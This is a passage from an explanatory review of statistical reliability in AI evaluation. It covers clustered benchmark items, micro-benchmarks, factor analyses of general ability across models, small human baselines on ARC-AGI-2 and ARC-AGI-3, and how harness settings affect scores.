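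Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K questions into templates and fills each template with different details. Qiu repeatedly gave a small mathematics model sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the model's score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. With ρ at about 0.74, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 independent problems.

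The usual error bars were about as wide for 10 templates as for 100, but with 10 templates the 95% intervals contained the model's overall score only 51% of the time.

The effect is weaker when items from the same source have less in common. The 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and for a typical system ρ is only about 0.03. Even so, Qiu found that 40 problems from two projects provide about as much information as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

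*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends standard errors that account for clusters, but these work only with a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tried a similar method that resamples whole projects. Its 95% intervals contained the overall score 53% of the time when the problems came from two projects, and never when they came from one, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from other systems' published results and used it to widen the usual intervals, they contained the overall score 94% or 95% of the time. Benchmark makers can avoid much of the problem by writing a hundred separate questions instead of ten versions each of ten questions.

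### How well short tests rank close competitors

Methods that choose a short test from a large benchmark, such as *tinyBenchmarks*, are designed to get more information from each question. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well this works for comparing pairs of models. They used results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. In each of 50 trials, they used some of the models to choose the questions, then checked whether the short test put pairs of other models in the same order as the full benchmark.

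How often a small sample ranks two models correctly depends heavily on the gap between their scores. When two models are 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method using 10 questions ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 500 questions, many methods, including random selection, were right more than 90% of the time.

Yauney and colleagues summarise each method of choosing questions by the smallest gap between two models at which it ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions from MMLU, that gap is 20 points for random selection and 12.5 for *tinyBenchmarks*. The best method with 10 questions is Anchor Points, which picks representative questions using earlier models' confidence in their answers. Its smallest gap is 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on GPQA. With about 250 or more questions from the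 three larger benchmarks, random selection is about as good as the other methods, and all of them meet the 80% threshold at gaps of 2 points.

Putting two models in the right order 80% of the time takes far fewer questions than the 460 needed to detect a gap of 5 points. It requires a real gap of 0.84 standard errors, while an 80% chance of a significant result requires 2.8. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, correct ordering takes about one eleventh as many. For models at 70% and 75% that disagree on 15% of questions, about 42 shared questions would be enough. The tester would still pick the wrong model one time in five and would not know when.

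Short tests are least reliable when models have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could reliably rank pairs less than 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were that close. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably rank the closest 21% of pairs. Ten well-chosen questions may be enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but a developer choosing between two good models needs hundreds. A model far ahead of the rest will usually rank first even on a short test.

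Choosing questions carefully can also work no better than choosing them at random. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested about 100 models on translated versions of GSM8K and MMLU. In each language, and for MMLU in each subject area, it kept the half of the questions that IRT rated most informative for a model of average ability. It then took models not used in the selection and compared their ranking on those questions with their ranking on all the questions.

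| How the questions were chosen | Rank correlation, GSM8K | Rank correlation, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| At random | about 0.96 | about 0.70 |

On MMLU, the most detailed statistical model did no better than random selection. The perfect result for difficulty alone may be unreliable, because each test had only about 33 questions and a variant that took the difficulties from the two-parameter model reached 0.93. Still, the results give reason not to assume that a more elaborate selection method is better. One possible explanation is that the highly discriminating questions were chosen for a model of average ability, and so were poor at ranking the strongest and weakest models. All the AI models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may differ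 for larger ones.

Question statistics from one language are also unreliable in another. The rank correlation between languages was about 0.5 for difficulty but only about 0.1 for discrimination. 48% of the GSM8K questions and 32% of the MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder than in English, after adjusting for some languages being harder overall. Choosing MMLU questions in one language and using them in another gave a rank correlation of 0.88 for selection by difficulty and 0.73 for the most detailed model.

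## How many models does a claim about general ability need?

A claim about general ability depends on whether the models that do well on one test also do well on others, so it needs enough models as well as enough questions. Seven or eight models can be enough to show that scores on several tests share a strong common factor. Showing how many separate abilities the tests measure requires far more models, and even thousands may not be enough to tell whether the common factor is an ability or mostly reflects the models' size.

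### From a table of scores to a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern. Factor analysis is a group of methods for studying such patterns. When applied to AI, it starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.

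The first step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Suppose models A, B and C score 50, 60 and 70 on one test and 40, 60 and 50 on another. Their distances from each test's average are −10, 0 and 10 on the first test and −10, 10 and 0 on the second. Multiplying each model's two distances and adding the results gives 100. Dividing by 200, which is the sum of the squared distances for each test, gives a correlation of 0.5.

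The second step is to find a few dimensions that account for most of the correlations. For example, two mathematics tests and two history tests might have correlations of 0.8 within a subject and 0.3 between subjects. Principal component analysis puts all four tests on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum is the first component, and here it weights the tests equally. Its variance, called the first eigenvalue, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.4. The eigenvalues of four tests add up to 4, so the first component explains 60% of the variance. The second component contrasts mathematics with history. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.2, or 30% of the variance.

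A test's loading is its correlation with a component. All four tests have loadings of 0.77 on the first component. The mathematics tests have loadings of 0.55 on the second component, and the history tests have loadings of −0.55. A researcher would probably call the first component general ability and the second a relative strength in mathematics.

Factor analysis in the narrower sense also allows each test some variance of its own, for example from a confusing answer format. If all the correlations were 0.8, the first principal component would explain 85% of the variance and a single factor 80%, so percentages from the two methods are not quite comparable.

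A general factor describes how models differ from each other, so a strong one can appear in a group of very weak models and doesn't mean that any of them is generally intelligent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also separates the statistical factor from the theory that a single capacity causes it. An alternative theory, proposed by Godfrey Thomson in 1916, is that tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills. If there were 100 unrelated skills and each test used 60 of them at random, two tests would share 36 on average and their scores would correlate at about 0.6, which would produce a general factor without any general ability.

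### Checking whether the data are adequate

The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure (KMO) indicates whether a set of tests has enough in common to be worth summarising. It compares the correlations r with the partial correlations p, which are what remains between two tests after adjusting for all the others:

KMO = sum of r² / (sum of r² + sum of p²)

If four tests all correlate at 0.8 with each other, the partial correlations are 0.31 and KMO is 0.87. Researchers usually regard KMO values above 0.8 as good. But a good value doesn't show that there are enough models, because copying every row of the table ten times would leave KMO the same.

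The simplest rule for deciding how many components to keep is to keep those with an eigenvalue above 1, since each explains more variance than a single test does. But with few models, chance alone often produces such eigenvalues. Parallel analysis therefore compares the real eigenvalues with those of random tables of the same size. Krakauer made these tables by shuffling each column of scores 10,000 times, which removes any link between the tests, and kept a component only if its eigenvalue exceeded 95% of the corresponding random ones.

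The test is easy to pass for the first component. With seven models and five tests, the threshold was about 2.9, and Krakauer's two groups of seven models had first eigenvalues of 4.57 and 3.87. So even seven models can show a common factor if their scores are closely related and the models are independent of one another.

A second factor is much harder to detect. With 22 models and four tests, the threshold for a second eigenvalue was 1.30, so parallel analysis would usually miss the mathematics and history factor in the earlier example, which has an eigenvalue of 1.2. In Krakauer's data for those 22 models, the first eigenvalue was 3.73, which left 0.27 for the other three together, so no second factor could have reached the threshold. Finding just one factor in such data is weak evidence that there is only one ability.

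Parallel analysis can also give the wrong number of factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite research in which it did so about a quarter of the time. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied two versions of it to their eight safety benchmarks, one indicated three factors and the other indicated two.

Common rules of thumb are to have at least 100 respondents, or five to ten per test. Strong correlations need fewer respondents than weak ones, so no fixed number suits every case. The table gives 95% intervals for a single correlation, calculated with the standard approximation for independent respondents.

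| Models | Observed correlation of 0.6 | Observed correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 29 | 0.30 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| 591 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.88 to 0.91 |

Separating two abilities requires showing that some correlations are higher than others. With ten models, the confidence intervals for correlations of 0.6 and 0.9 overlap widely, but with 100 models there is a clear gap between them.

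### What the studies found

In the earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 of HELM's language tasks. They found three factors rather than a single ability, and called them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together, the three factors explained 82% of the variance.

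That analysis estimated more than 100 loadings and error variances from 29 models, and it fit the data poorly (0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum). The reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor may reflect how OpenAI trained them more than it reflects reasoning in language models generally. Burnell and colleagues found similar factors with a second method, but from the same 29 models. They recommend repeating the study with a larger sample.

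Ilić and Gignac started with far more AI models, 3,862 from a public leaderboard, and kept 591 after comparing scores and names to remove near-duplicates. They expected the 12 tests to measure four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the four-factor model gave impossible results, including negative variances. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly too. Their final model has a general factor that explains 66% of the variance and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. It also includes extra links between three pairs of similar tests. They added one of these links after seeing where the model fitted badly, so the model needs checking on new data.

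*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, and for these models the first principal component explained 90% of the variance.

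| Study | Models analysed | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor, 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | one factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component, 90% |

In people, a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores. The higher figures for models are hard to interpret because they depend on which tests the researchers included. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, and some of these correlate with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the 12 tests measures spatial ability, which is one reason Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor artificial general intelligence. They also point out that benchmarks with hundreds of questions measure more reliably than most human tests, which raises the correlations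 between benchmarks.

A different choice of tests might well weaken the factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles and found a correlation of only 0.09 between the models' puzzle scores and their averages on standard benchmarks. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

### A rise and fall based on 22 models

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and then weakened, as developers began to specialise their models in reasoning, coding and tool use. To support this, Krakauer divides 22 models into four periods and analyses their scores on four benchmarks.

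| Period | Models | Variance explained by first component | Second eigenvalue as reported | Second eigenvalue rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The reported second eigenvalues appear to be too high. In the last period, the first eigenvalue is 2.56 (64% of 4) and the reported second is 1.88. These add up to 4.44, but the eigenvalues of four tests can't add up to more than 4. The calculation probably divides by the number of models n at one step and by n − 1 at another, which would inflate every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1). The last column corrects for this by multiplying the reported values by (n − 1)/n. For the two middle periods, the corrected values match those in Krakauer's appendix. The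 correction is largest for the smallest groups. Krakauer writes that the second eigenvalue exceeds 1 in both the first and last periods, but after the correction it does so only in the last.

Even the corrected figures mean little with three or four models. With n models, at most n − 1 eigenvalues are above zero. Two models can differ along only one dimension, so the first component always explains 100% of the variance. With three models, the first component would explain about 72% on average even if the four tests were unrelated. Krakauer's 79% for the first period is barely higher. With four models, unrelated tests would give roughly 60%, close to the 64% in the last period. The three possible eigenvalues then average 1.33, so a second eigenvalue of 1.41 is unremarkable.

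Krakauer acknowledges much of this. He calls the results provisional, says that parallel analysis cannot be applied to the last period, and describes that period's second factor as a descriptive observation. He relies more on the fall between the two middle periods, from 92% to 80% (or to 77% when he adds GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark).

The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 with eight models to 0.73 with seven, but that fall could also be due to chance. For a single pair of benchmarks, a drop of that size is less than one standard error. An average over six pairs is somewhat steadier, but all six correlations are calculated from the same few models.

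The correlations could also have fallen because the later models were more alike, which lowers correlations just as it lowers reliability. If each benchmark score is a model's general ability plus an unrelated part with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between two benchmarks is 0.90 (225/250) when the standard deviation of ability is 15 points, but 0.72 (64/89) when it is 8. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, but the sample is too small to distinguish that from a narrower range of ability.

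Two of his other findings have similar problems. After removing the general factor from the five benchmarks, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The average would be about −0.25 whatever the models are like, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. MATH and GPQA Diamond stay positively correlated, as do GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval. These pairs are more informative than the average and might reflect narrower abilities.

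Krakauer also reports that the general factor "rotated" by 6.4 degrees when he added DeepSeek V3, meaning that the benchmarks' weights changed. The change is small, since the old and new weights have a similarity of 0.994 on a scale where 1 means identical. It also depends on one model, since removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set of 19 moved the weights by nearly as much (5.6 degrees).

### Why models are not independent respondents

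The usual formulas treat respondents as independent, but many models are modified versions of the same base model. Of the 29 models in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, 21 came from three companies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, but these had only 64 distinct architectures.

The design effect, used earlier for questions that share a source, gives a rough idea of the loss. If 591 models belonged to families of 20, and scores within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 591 models would then be worth about 56 independent ones. Adding more variants hardly helps, because at that correlation a family can never count for more than two independent models, however large it is. (The formula applies to averages and is only approximate for correlations.)

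Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models. Their method of removing near-duplicates therefore made little difference, but the remaining models may still not have been independent. Copies barely change the correlations but make them look more certain than they are. Parallel analysis has the same weakness, because it compares the data with random tables in which every row is independent.

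Running the same model again doesn't add a respondent either. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* explains that repeated queries can reduce the noise in one model's answers but provide no information about how models differ. It also shows that related models can resemble each other. On MMLU's high-school government and politics questions, models with similar average results fell into separate bands when plotted by estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral.

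Release dates also make benchmark scores correlate, because newer models tend to do better on every benchmark. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. In Krakauer's data, release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five benchmarks. When he removed this trend, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Much of the general factor therefore remains among models released at about the same time, at least in this sample of 19.

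The population that the models represent is also unclear. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing, and that the available models change quickly. A factor found among the open models of 2024 may not describe the leading models of 2026.

### Model size and ability

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so a general factor could largely measure model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). Kearns tested this on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and argues that such factors are mainly stand-ins for size.

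The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average fell to 0.48. Model size therefore explains part of the correlation, but a substantial part remains.

Kearns then compared several factor models. In the standard one, the largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and model size explained 47% of the differences in AI models' scores on that factor. His own "structured capabilities" model includes size directly and assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. There, no single factor dominates, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

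His results support a weaker conclusion. When he also tried the S-shaped curve without including size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so the curve seems to have removed the dominant factor. All three new factors are also still clearly related to size.

Size and general ability can both explain the same results. A larger model may do better on many tasks because its size gives it more general ability, just as older children know more words. To find out whether a general factor exists apart from size, researchers would need to compare models of similar size from many families.

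In a second experiment, Kearns tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a new task. He omitted one of the 19 tasks at a time and estimated abilities from the other 18. He then used the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict how the top 20% would do on the omitted task.

| Prediction based on | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
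| Size alone | 3.561 |

The thesis presents the first result as an improvement over principal components, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, which could easily happen by chance, and one task accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. Size alone, by contrast, gave the worst predictions on all 19 tasks, so scores on other tasks contain useful information about a model that its size doesn't. This suggests the common factor isn't just size, though all 19 are multiple-choice tasks from one benchmark.

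### Question statistics from a few models

Having too few models also causes problems when questions are chosen by how well they separate strong models from weak ones. The discrimination index compares the top and bottom 27% of models, which with eight models means two in each group. Suppose 1,000 questions are unrelated to ability, and every model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. The chance that both top models pass a question and both bottom models fail it is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, so about 60 of the 1,000 questions would have a perfect index. A benchmark made of those 60 would perfectly separate the original top two models from the bottom two, but it would not measure the ability of new ones. With 20 models and five in each group, only about one of the 1,000 questions would have a perfect index.

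Item response theory has a related problem. If every model above a certain ability passes a question and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination has no upper limit. With eight models ranked by ability, 7 of the 256 possible patterns of right and wrong answers split the models this way. If every pattern were equally likely, about 27 questions in 1,000 would show such a split by chance.

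Even dozens of models may not be enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split up to 192 models into two halves. They used one half to find the 25 questions with the highest discrimination on a benchmark, then measured those questions' discrimination again with the other half. Most of the original discrimination was specific to the models in the first half. On average, the questions kept only 28% of it on AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

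Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend starting the analysis with the assumption that extreme values are unlikely, which pulls high estimates toward more ordinary ones. The 25 questions then kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination. The assumption makes the statistics more stable but can't supply the missing information, so with eight models the estimates would depend mostly on it.

In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found that uncertainty about the questions shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of independent models. Each model can be more informative if researchers record the probability it gives to the correct answer, instead of only whether it was right. Adding 50 models with these probabilities to 100 without them improved the estimates slightly more than adding 100 models marked right or wrong. But some developers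 don't provide the probabilities, and there may be no direct way to get them from models that reason before they answer.

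## What does a comparison with a small group of people show?

Benchmarks designed to find a gap between people and AI often rely on results from about ten people per task. That is enough to show that someone without training can do a task, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a typical person does, which is what many readers take a "human score" to mean. The ARC-AGI tests are a good example because ARC Prize has released unusually detailed human data for them.

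### The "100%" on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on 407 people. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, with two guesses each, and a puzzle qualified for the benchmark if at least two of them solved it. Every puzzle in the benchmark met this rule, so the leaderboard lists humans at 100%, a figure that describes the group's combined results. The average participant tried only 33 puzzles, so the study could not show whether any one person can solve all 120 in the semi-private set, the unpublished puzzles ARC Prize uses to score commercial models.

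ARC-AGI-2 is much harder for people than the original ARC-AGI, even though the leaderboard's human figures make it look slightly easier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a task from the first benchmark and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The leaderboard's human figure for the original is 98%, which was one person's score on all 100 private tasks.

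A group can score 100% even when its members individually score far lower. If nine people each have a 53% chance of solving a task, at least two of them will solve it 99% of the time. When researchers gave the original puzzles to 1,729 online workers, the workers solved 64% of the public evaluation tasks on average, but 99% of the tasks had at least one solver among the ten or so people who tried each one.

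A chart in ARC-AGI-2's technical report shows that about 4.8 people on average solved each task in the semi-private set. The success rate depends on how many people tried each task, which is a little uncertain. It was 53% if nine people did and 48% if ten did. However, 407 people tried 33 puzzles each from an initial pool of 1,848, which would mean only about 7.3 attempts per puzzle and a success rate of 66%. ARC Prize's website also gives an average of 60%, but it's unclear which tasks that covers. A typical participant probably solved between half and two thirds of the semi-private tasks.

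How close a system seemed to human performance depended on which human score it was compared with. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%, which was about half the human score of 100% but slightly above the human score of 53%. A year later, the choice no longer matters for the best systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25% on the private tasks, well above every estimate of the human average.

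### How very hard tasks get in

The two-solver rule lets in some tasks that few people can solve. If one person in nine can solve a task, the chance that none of nine testers solves it is (8/9)⁹, or 35%, and the chance that exactly one does is 39%. In the remaining 26% of cases, two or more testers solve it and the task passes.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance of passing with nine testers |
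|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 11% | 26% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 98% |

The number of such tasks in the benchmark depends on how many candidates the designers try out. More than 300 of the ARC-AGI-2 candidates failed the rule, so the pool contained many hard tasks, and some that passed must have been nearly as hard.

The test results also make these tasks look easier than they are. When a task that one person in nine can solve passes the rule, an average of 2.3 of the nine testers have solved it, but a new group of nine would average only one solver. The same bias arises when a model is scored on the answers that were used to select questions it failed, except that here the bias raises the human score instead of lowering the model's.

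### Ten players per game in ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. About ten people played each of the benchmark's 135 games, with one attempt each. ARC Prize reports 458 participants, while the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486, who played 414 candidate games. About a third of those games were included in the benchmark.

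Again, a game passed only if at least two people finished the whole game. With ten players, a game that one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance of passing. Developers could revise a game that failed and have it tested again. If the revision made no difference, a second round would raise the chance of passing to 46%.

The results ARC Prize has released for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 plays, a success rate of 42%. One game, lp85, had only 15 completions in 54 plays. Without it, the rate is 45%.

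The success rates vary a great deal, as these four games show. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval for the share of similar players who would finish.

| Game | Plays | Completed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 72% to 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 43% to 90% |
| re86 | 11 | 5 | 21% to 72% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 4% to 40% |

"100% solvable by humans" and a 42% success rate are both correct. The 100% means that at least two people finished every game, and the 42% is the share of plays that ended in success. ARC Prize adds that five or more people typically finished each game, which is true of 16 of the 25 public games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the private games, which determine models' official scores, are significantly more difficult for both people and AI, so the human success rate on them is probably below 42%.

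### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as on whether the player finishes the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), a report on an early trial with three public games, explains that the designers count actions because some of those games could be solved by brute force. The best AI entry in the trial took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. Counting actions lowers the score of a player who succeeds that way.

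Each game has several levels. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a actions, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The paper's text caps the score at 115%, but its formula puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%. Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the total score is the average over all games.

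Suppose a model plays a five-level game and gets stuck on the last level.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0% |

The game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) / 15, or 32%, although the model finished four of the five levels. Without the squaring, it would be 43%. Another rule limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that fails only the last of five levels can't score more than 67%, however few actions it uses.

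When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player. Critics objected to calling this human performance, since the second-best of ten people has beaten eight of them. The second-best player could also be a different person on every level, so a model had to match a composite player who may not exist. Critics also complained that squaring penalises a model that is somewhat slower than people, that the weights favour the levels where models are weakest, and that the cap hides any performance far above the human level.

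In April, ARC Prize moved the baseline to the median player on each level, mainly to account for luck. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions, so with a tight baseline, a player who reasoned well could still lose points. ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%, because people who easily beat the baseline on every level but one scored below 100% overall. A high score on one level can now offset a low score on another, so a total of 100% no longer means that a model matched the baseline on every level.

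Suppose five people finish a level in 18, 20, 30, 34 and 50 actions, and a model takes 40. The model scores 25% against the old baseline, which is the second-best player's 20 actions, and 56% against the new one, which is the median player's 30. The change has no effect on the hardest levels. With only two or three finishers, the median player is still the second-best, because ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two when the number of finishers is even, according to its scoring documentation. ARC Prize estimates that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

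ARC Prize kept the squaring and the weights. It argues that a model needing twice as many actions as people shouldn't get half the score, and that the first level is a tutorial that a random player may finish. Those are reasonable choices for a test of efficient learning, but they make low scores hard to interpret. A model that finishes only the first of five levels, at human speed, gets 7% for the game.

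The baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck. For the last level of bp35, it comes from the only two of 14 players who finished. People therefore score well below 100% on average when measured against this baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the released game logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

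### From under 1% to 100%

The first models scored far below even 48%. The best score at launch was 0.5%, and in May ARC Prize still measured 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The table shows later results on the semi-private games, with the standard harness and with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
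| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from Faisal, and the Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The claim in that headline compares scores from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, which are used for official scores.

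ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after models learned to finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved and its effort set to the maximum, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

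Counting actions leaves out the money spent. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. By cost, people were still about 27 times as efficient. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency, because a person and a model can take similar actions without understanding the game in the same way.

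### Which harness measures the ability?

The gap between Astra's two scores is larger than most differences between competing models. OpenAI had identified the likely cause in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game is a 64-by-64 grid that takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 fit within that limit.

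OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of losing them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. ARC Prize's second harness for Astra, the Provider Adapter, uses the same two features.

Summarising may matter as much as preserving the reasoning. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and with the adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all of them. The lowest score came with reasoning effort set to "none", where Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness. If that setting turns private reasoning off, there was little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from better handling of the game's history.

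ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down. Using the same interface for every company also makes comparisons simpler. Harnesses can contain a lot of human ingenuity. In one experiment, researchers built harnesses using three of the public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A score like 97.1% partly measures how well the researchers understood that kind of game.

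The argument for the adapter is that it contains nothing about ARC-AGI-3 and uses the same settings OpenAI uses to train its models and run its products. People who played the games could remember what they had just been thinking, and a test that erased their thoughts after every move would measure something other than learning. Chollet largely accepted this in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if they are available to every customer and testers report them along with the cost.

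The adapter seems the better choice for measuring how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game, which is the ability ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. Forced forgetting is an irrelevant demand, much like the strict answer format in the invented planning test Plan-40. The standard harness suits the narrower question of how well a model manages with only the notes it chooses to keep. It also favors some models over others. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 points with adapters, so most of the gap depends on how they cope with losing their reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

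Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake under either view. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% made this mistake. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. With much the same settings that gave Astra 99.9%, Sol scored only 38.3%, and on easier games, so the model made a large difference too.

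Scores from harnesses built for the benchmark are harder to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and plan with it. They ran a second model on any game with a score below 80 and kept the higher result, which raises the average partly by luck. Scores on the public games are also weak evidence on their own, since ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

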